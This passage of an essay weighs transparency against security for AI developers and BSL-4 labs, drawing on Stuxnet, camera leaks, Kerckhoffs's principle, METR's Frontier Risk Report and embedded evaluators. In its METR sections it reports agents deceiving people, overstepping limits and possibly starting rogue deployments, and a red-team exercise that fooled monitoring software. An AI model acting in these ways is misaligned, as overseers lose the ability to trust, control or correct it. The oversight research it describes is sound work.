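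These numbers matched some in the code of Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that had been sabotaging centrifuges. The match strengthened the case that Natanz was the worm's target. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) says that the researchers had expected the plant's design to be top secret, but learned much about it by studying Iranian television footage frame by frame.

The firm published the screenshot with red lines drawn between the stages. In February 2012, Iranian television showed new control-room displays that also had red lines, and Langner joked that someone at Natanz must have read the post. The footage showed the exact arrangement of a larger group of 174 centrifuges and of a newer model. The plant let a television crew film the screens even though outsiders had already explained publicly what they revealed. A lab with cameras running all day would have many more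 chances to make this mistake.

Deleting published footage may not keep its contents secret. In January 2016, a short Iranian documentary gave the public its first view of another centrifuge, the IR-8. Someone later removed the film from YouTube, but researchers at King's College London had seen it and updated their visual guide, Project Alpha's *Iran centrifuge field guide* (2016).

However, the photographs probably did not make the sabotage possible. Langner dates the first version of Stuxnet to 2007, the year before Ahmadinejad's tour. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and, in Langner's view, must have tested the worm on working centrifuges. They got it into Natanz through contractors, who carried infected laptops and USB sticks past the guards. RAND cites reporting that a mole working for Dutch intelligence helped. A capable state could therefore attack the plant without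 the published photographs, which mostly helped independent analysts understand what had happened.

Some images also gave other countries evidence about Iran's nuclear programme. Reading the Pictures (2007) quoted a news report that American intelligence analysts had studied photographs of Natanz and concluded that Iran still faced "significant technical problems" in enriching uranium. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022), an official Iranian video was one of the only public sources on a new workshop. Images that weaken a plant's security can also reassure or warn its rivals, which is one purpose of monitoring a lab.

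### Screens, keys and hacked cameras

Screens in an AI lab could be at least as revealing as those at Natanz. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal certain algorithmic secrets. Footage could also expose passwords. In a frame from 2010, Langner noticed pink notes stuck to the control-room monitors and remarked that in a Western plant these would most likely hold login details. The writing was too blurred to read, but a sharper camera might have captured it.

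Researchers have also copied door keys from photographs taken at a distance, recovered speech from silent video of a vibrating crisp packet, and extracted an encryption key from footage of a device's power light. These experiments are a reason to keep cameras away from sensitive equipment, but they took place in favourable conditions and don't prove that every office video reveals confidential information.

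A lab could use software to blur screens and faces before sending out a feed. The software would work most of the time, but with a live feed a single failure could expose a password to everyone watching.

Restricting the feed to approved viewers reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. RAND cites a 2021 breach at Verkada, a company that runs security cameras for its customers, in which hackers accessed about 150,000 cameras, including some in Tesla factories and jails. Any lab that installs cameras for inspectors should assume that an attacker may see the same footage, and should aim the cameras accordingly.

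### Attacks on people

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, of Texas. Semafor reported a second attack on the home within two days. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him. On July 8, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

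The attacks show that people who lead AI companies face real danger, but they provide little evidence about the effect of opening labs to view. Altman is famous, so people can learn his name and what he looks like without a camera in OpenAI's offices.

Ordinary employees have more to lose from exposure because few strangers know who they are. A public feed would show their faces and working hours, and sometimes what they have access to. Viewers could use face-recognition software to find their names, and from there their families and addresses. A developer could keep employees' faces out of the video for very little money, while guarding 200 households around the clock, as SL5 might require, would cost many millions of dollars a year.

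Biologists have faced such attacks too. In August 2008, someone firebombed the home of a University of California, Santa Cruz biologist who used mice in his research, and he and his family had to escape from an upper floor. Days earlier, leaflets listing local researchers' home addresses had turned up in a café. Universities routinely publish their professors' names, so the danger came from the addresses.

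Viewers could also accuse the wrong person. The FBI pursued Steven Hatfill for years over the anthrax letters, despite having trained investigators and access to the evidence. Strangers watching a live feed would have much less information, and some might post a technician's face online before the lab could explain.

NIH's draft accident reports offer a reasonable compromise, since they would name only the scientist in charge. This holds people with authority publicly accountable for their decisions without exposing a graduate student who dropped a flask. Junior staff are hard to keep anonymous on video unless it shows only hands and equipment, as the CDC's cameras did. An AI company could protect junior employees in its log by replacing their names with code numbers, provided someone outside the company held the list matching numbers to people.

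### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security experts have a well-known argument against protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on a secret design, because the enemy might capture it. Only the key should have to stay secret, and users can change it if they suspect someone has learned it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later wrote, more bluntly, that "the enemy knows the system being used."

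In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this tradition to arguments about openness in AI. They say a company that relies on secrecy may feel safer than it is, because attackers can still find hidden flaws. If outsiders can examine the system, some will report its flaws, and other companies can learn from them. For instance, NIST, the American standards agency, has chosen encryption methods through competitions in which every design is public and anyone may try to break it.

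Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to using concealment as the main defence. They also note that most security researchers favour staged disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the system's owner first and the public only after the owner has had time to fix it.

The principle holds for most of the measures that protect model weights. Strong encryption, a rule that two people must approve each copy and a physical limit on outgoing data still work when an attacker has read about them. RAND published its whole list of recommended measures, and the SL5 task force published its draft and asked for criticism, which neither group could have done responsibly if describing these defences made them useless.

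RAND still wants a developer at SL4 to keep the details of its security arrangements secret. Some measures depend on this secrecy. At SL3, for example, RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and setting an alarm to go off when anyone opens it. Such decoys work only if thieves cannot tell them from the real weights, and many experts doubt that they work even then. A company can publish the general design of its security without saying which server holds the decoy.

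The principle fits buildings less well because few physical secrets can be changed as easily as a key. A lab can replace an exposed password in minutes and a guard schedule in days, but it cannot easily change its layout, and its employees cannot change their faces. A hacker abroad can also try thousands of times at little risk, while a burglar who wants to learn the layout and routines has to visit the site, where someone may notice. A public feed would let the burglar learn them without taking that risk.

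For each detail, a lab should therefore ask whether its defences would still hold if an attacker knew that detail, and how quickly the lab could change it after a leak. Types of locks and rules for approving visitors usually pass this test, but guard movements, freezer contents and staff home addresses do not. The law on select agents rightly lets federal agencies withhold a lab's security measures.

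Concealment can also protect bad security from criticism. In 2008, GAO auditors examined the perimeters of the five BSL-4 labs then operating in the United States. Three had all or nearly all of the 15 protections they looked for, but the other two lacked many of them, including cameras covering every outside entrance. GAO published its findings without naming the labs, but reporters soon identified the two weak ones. A year later, one had made many improvements and the other only a few. The report may have helped a would-be thief, but it also put pressure on two labs whose poor security few outsiders had known about.

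Staged disclosure would have reduced the risk to those labs. The auditors could have told the labs first, given them a deadline and published the findings once the repairs were complete or the deadline had passed. The delay would have to be longer than for software flaws, because installing fences and cameras takes months. Viewers of a livestream would see an unguarded entrance as soon as the lab did, and perhaps sooner.

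## Letting inspectors see what the public does not

An inspector bound by a confidentiality agreement can read an AI developer's training logs without passing them to competitors or thieves. The public then has to rely on the inspector's account. Labs can also protect secrets by delaying the release of records, sealing them until something goes wrong, or using an automated check that returns only a yes or a no.

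| | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the public must trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted assessors | Internal records, models, interviews | A partly redacted report | The assessors | The company steers them, or they grow too friendly |
| Managed access | A visit, with some things covered | An answer to one suspicion | The inspectors | The evidence is under the cover |
| Delayed release | Full records | The same records, later | Whoever stores them | The harm comes first |
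| Sealed recording | Footage or logs | Nothing, unless an incident opens the seal | The key holders | Nobody notices the incident in time |
| Technical check | Secret data | A yes or a no | Whoever built the device | Someone feeds it false data |

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and answered written questions. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, why they might try it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

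According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no agents that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

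In the most revealing test, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but METR judged that the software would have caught him almost immediately if it had been reading his notes. METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard, because they write out their reasoning on hard problems where monitors can read it. No outsider could have learned this from Anthropic's published documents, and a public log of the exercise would have shown attackers how to switch the monitors off.

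METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the rest, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

Ajeya Cotra of METR described the drawbacks in Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the answers went through the companies' lawyers and communications staff before reaching METR. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" For months, only a tiny group within METR could discuss the evidence. The researcher at Anthropic could not tell his own manager how the exercise was going. When METR could talk to more experts, those experts raised many considerations that the small group had missed.

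Secrecy therefore made the analysis worse as well as hiding it from the public. An assessor could reduce this problem by clearing a dozen outside experts to read the evidence before it reaches its conclusions, but this would add a dozen people who might leak the evidence.

### Assessors with desks

Companies have since given assessors more access. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish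 everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

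METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the most informative evidence. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can use these disclosures to see how much of the estimate they must take on trust, though they cannot check the estimate itself.

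The same work shows why somebody should read both versions of a document. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, since Anthropic also thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, but it left out doubts that would hardly have helped a competitor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

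OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo in an interview that managers ignored an alarm, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

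Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but objected that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. METR, for instance, may set its own priorities only within one selected training run. This access still comes earlier than traditional testing, which starts once the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the cyberattack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

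Every assessor is another target for thieves. In February 2026, METR described how it protects confidential information. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and practises answering awkward questions with new staff. It also records slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong.

### Covering the equipment

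Chemical weapons inspections have the most detailed rules about what inspectors may and may not see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country. The treaty's executive council has 12 hours to block the inspection by a three-quarters majority. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. While the inspectors wait to enter, they can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

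Inside, the host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. It may also limit the analysis of samples to the presence or absence of chemicals the treaty lists. If a drug company wants to protect a secret recipe, for example, an inspector can swab a valve and run the sample through an instrument that reports only matches with the treaty's list. The inspector then learns whether the valve carried a nerve agent without learning which drug the plant makes. A host that refuses access to something must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

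The procedure's weak point is that it gives a lab time to destroy evidence. Nerve agents leave traces that are hard to remove, but a lab could sterilise a tank of bacteria in much less than 108 hours. The procedure is also politically difficult to start, and no country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

Random selection would suit AI developers well. Suppose a company declares 1,000 training runs and has misdescribed 50 of them. An inspector who picks 20 at random and reads their full records has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false description. With 60 records the chance is about 96 per cent, and the company still keeps the other 940 private. Sampling is much less likely to detect isolated cheating than repeated cheating. If the company has misdescribed only one run, a sample of 60 has a 6 per cent chance of including it.

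### A detector with two lights

Nuclear inspectors have a harder problem, because an ordinary measurement of a warhead would reveal its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an "information barrier", a device that measures something secret and displays only the conclusion.

The host brings a sealed container that supposedly holds plutonium from a weapon. Instruments record the gamma rays and neutrons coming from it. A shielded computer checks whether the mix of plutonium isotopes matches weapons material and whether the container holds more than an agreed minimum of plutonium, then shows a green or red light. Nobody sees the readings, and the computer keeps no copy of them.

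The host fears that the device might secretly store the readings, while the inspectors fear that it might always show green. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors randomly choose one to measure the container and another to take home and dismantle. The device that measured the container stays with the host. Engineers built working prototypes, but the governments never used the system routinely.

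In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak (a computer scientist now at OpenAI) and Robert Goldston published a method for inspecting a nuclear warhead without recording its structure. It compares the warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through the warhead into a bank of detectors, and the pattern of counts would normally reveal its structure. To prevent this, the host loads each detector in advance with a secret number of counts.

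Suppose a genuine warhead would add 3,000 counts to one detector and 7,000 to another. The host starts them at 7,000 and 3,000, so both finish at 10,000. The inspector sees 10,000 on every detector and learns only that the warheads match. A fake would leave some totals wrong, unless the host had adjusted the starting counts to match the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the genuine warhead and which on the one being inspected. A cheating host has at most a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding detection in one round, and at most a 1 in 32 chance, about 3 per cent, over five rounds.

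A "zero-knowledge proof" convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works for warheads because the two sides can agree on what to compare. There is no agreed example of a safe AI model, so a similar check on AI has to test something narrower.

### Late and sealed records

Delayed release is the simplest of these arrangements because it needs no inspectors. It works well for records, such as training logs, that lose commercial value faster than they lose value as evidence. The recipe for an enhanced virus is a poor candidate because it may be as dangerous in ten years as it is today.

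A delay also gives the lab time to alter the records. To show that it hasn't, the lab can publish a daily "hash", a short string of characters that a program computes from the log. Changing one entry would change the string, but nobody can reconstruct the log from the string. When the lab releases the log two years later, anyone can recompute the string and compare. A match proves that nobody has edited the log since the lab published the string, though not that the original entries were true or complete.

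Airlines have long used sealed recordings. A cockpit voice recorder captures everything the pilots say, but US investigators may not release the audio to the public. They publish a transcript of only the relevant parts. Pilots can talk freely on an ordinary flight because nobody will listen to the recording. Sealing laboratory recordings in the same way would address much of the worry that recording makes staff less candid.

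A lab has to keep its recordings until investigators need them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and nobody switched it off after the landing, so it recorded over the accident. Congress later required recorders that keep 25 hours. A lab would need to keep recordings far longer, since investigators did not ask Bruce Ivins about his night-time hours in the anthrax suite until more than three years after the 2001 letters were mailed.

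Someone also has to hold the key to a sealed recording. Iran kept the IAEA's footage from 2021 onwards, so only the country under inspection could open it. Splitting the key among several holders is safer. It takes two points to fix a straight line on a graph. If the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, two people who each hold one point can find it together, but neither learns anything about it alone. With a curve instead of a line, the same method can require any three of five holders to cooperate.

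Suppose each of the five holders has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt, enough to open the recording improperly, is about 0.9 per cent. If each instead has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to cooperate, the chance that an honest investigation fails is also about 0.9 per cent. These figures assume that the holders act independently, but five officials who answer to the same president would act more like a single holder.

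### Checking AI training without reading it

Garfinkel described ways for computers to search private records without collecting them. In one example, a robber has held up three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all three. With secure multiparty computation, the phone companies' computers can exchange scrambled data and produce only the matching names, so the police don't have to collect and compare tens of thousands of phone records. Garfinkel believed that Estonia had used a related method to detect tax fraud without collecting companies' accounts. Regulators could use the same approach to find a customer who had ordered parts of one dangerous gene from several DNA makers, without seeing the makers' other orders.

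*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way for inspectors to verify AI training runs. The chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights during training, and the developer would keep a transcript of the run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and match each one to a declared run. They would then rerun a short stretch of the training on a computer both sides trusted, to check that the declared data and settings produced those weights. The weights and data could stay in a secure building throughout.

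Inspectors can use the method to show that a developer trained the model it declared, in the way it declared, but not that the training data are harmless. A hidden loyalty taught through that data would go undetected unless someone also searched for it. Inspectors also need a reliable count of the world's advanced chips, because a run on unregistered chips leaves no fingerprint for them to collect. Two honest runs can differ slightly because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so inspectors have to allow some mismatch, but not enough to hide cheating.

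In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent approaches, using security features inside chips, separate devices attached to chips, and people, including whistleblowers. They expected that governments could eventually combine these to check each other's compliance, but warned that many of the devices did not yet exist or lacked serious testing. Until the devices are built and tested, verification will have to rely mostly on the personnel-based methods, and METR's work is the main practical trial of them.

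### Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen asked whether a whole society could use such guarantees. He was responding to Bostrom's idea that only very effective policing might save a world with cheap weapons of mass destruction. Nielsen wanted what he called "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that could detect and suppress catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now, with most kinds of privacy and most scientific research intact.

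Nielsen used "provable" to mean mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. A cryptographer might prove that a program can reveal only the names that appear on three lists, but nobody can prove in the same way that an official will not misuse those names. Guarding against misuse therefore takes courts, rival overseers and penalties.

Nielsen was hopeful about improving surveillance because agencies now mostly design and run it with little outside oversight or competition, and rarely divide the work among people with different motives. He pointed to the messaging app Signal as an example of what designers can do when they put users first. He left the design of the system for later work, including who would define a catastrophic threat and who could change the definition. A government that controlled the definition could expand it to cover its opponents,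 and the cryptography would then protect everyone's privacy except theirs. A laboratory is an easier place to try the idea, because the list of forbidden acts is shorter and the staff have agreed to work under rules.

### Rules for two labs

The following design applies these tools to two hypothetical labs, an AI developer and a BSL-4 lab. In both cases, the lab proposes which passages to withhold and an outside inspector must approve each omission, which no American AI disclosure law now requires. If the lab and the inspector disagree, a judge decides in private, and the disputed passage stays unpublished until the ruling.

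| | Who sees it, and when | What the lab may withhold | Objection it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: safety documents | Public at release; inspectors see the full text | Attack prompts until fixed; server locations | Dangerous know-how | Readers cannot repeat every test |
| AI: training and access logs | Inspectors within an hour; public list of large runs after three months, fuller logs after two years | Weights, customers' data and dangerous biology | Loss of a technical lead | The public cannot spot a run in progress |
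| AI: video of data-centre doors and machines | Sealed for five years; three of five key holders can open it | Everything, unless an incident opens the seal | Theft and sabotage | It cannot stop a theft |
| BSL-4: minutes and accident reports | Public within 30 days; local health officer at once | Sequences of enhanced viruses, room numbers, junior staff's names | Dangerous know-how; attacks on staff | Other scientists must apply for details |
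| BSL-4: door and freezer logs | Regulator at once; yearly totals for the public | Schedules and stocks, from the public | Theft | Neighbours cannot see odd hours |
| BSL-4: video of benches and freezers | Regulator when an alarm sounds; the rest sealed for five years | All footage, from the public | Theft; dangerous know-how | The public depends on the regulator |

Suppose an engineer's account starts an undeclared run on 2,000 chips. A copy of the log entry reaches the inspector within an hour. The inspector asks the company's safety chief for an explanation and, if none arrives by the next day, tells the board and the regulator. This route matters most if the chief executive ordered the run. The company also publishes a daily hash of its logs, so nobody can delete the entry unnoticed before the public list comes out. Competitors eventually learn that the run took place and how large it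 was, but get the method only two years later.

If someone opens a freezer alone in the BSL-4 lab at two in the morning, the freezer log triggers an alarm, and a duty officer at the regulator watches the camera and phones the room. If the scientist is rescuing samples from a failing freezer, the officer takes no further action. If the scientist doesn't answer, guards block the exit. Nobody outside the lab and the regulator learns which freezer holds what. The officer might still miss a thief who took a few drops during approved daytime work, because no alarm would sound.

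The costs are modest for large organisations. Ten inspectors at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, less than 1 per cent of revenue for any developer above California's $500 million revenue threshold. Forty cameras recording continuously at two megabits per second would produce about 1,600 terabytes of footage in five years. Storing that much would cost about $95,000 a year, assuming a price of $5 per terabyte a month. The duty officers would cost much more, so several BSL-4 labs should share them.

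The larger drawback is that the public loses the chance to catch what the inspectors miss. The Sunshine Project found an infection at Texas A&M that the regulator had not heard about. Under this design, the project could have read an accident report if the university had filed one, but it would have had no live record to check the report against. Filtered transparency in the AI Futures Project's plan and tiered access to biological data have the same drawback.

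### Can a guest be a watchdog?

Inspectors who depend on a company for access may stop asking hard questions. Gyges (2026) made this case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR itself acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that some of those staff work from the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside.

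Bank supervision gives reason to worry that inspectors will defer to the companies they inspect, even when they have legal powers. Carmen Segarra, an examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who worked inside Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded her colleagues and said her bosses had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed fired her in 2012. It rejected her account, and a court threw out her lawsuit, but the recordings, which journalists published in 2014, captured supervisors being strikingly deferential to the bank.

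METR's defenders can point to its conduct as evidence that it is not a captured inspector. Donations fund it, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. In May 2026 METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In November it told readers that most of the best evidence was missing.

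That is a good answer to the charge that assessors are too friendly, but they still depend on the company for access. Anthropic has tolerated criticism so far, while its leaders want credit for openness. It might withdraw access from an assessor that found something ruinous.

In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders proposed that each company host several independent organisations and let them disagree in public. Assessors would have the same access as highly privileged employees and could go straight to the board. They would also have secure funding and protection from retaliatory lawsuits, even after an unflattering report. Companies could redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded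 Evaluations* (2026) adds that each developer should state specific safety claims. Assessors would try to verify or falsify these claims and report on them publicly, and the specificity would make it harder for a friendly assessor to be vague.

These conditions are voluntary. A law could make them rights by giving assessors access that a company cannot revoke and paying the assessors from a levy on all large developers, much as New York funds its new AI office. It could also require assessors to rotate between companies every few years, although this would sacrifice some expertise. The law could also make assessors publish a list of everything they asked to see and whether the company agreed. The list would reveal few secrets, and the public could use it to judge how open the company was and how much the assessors tried to find out.
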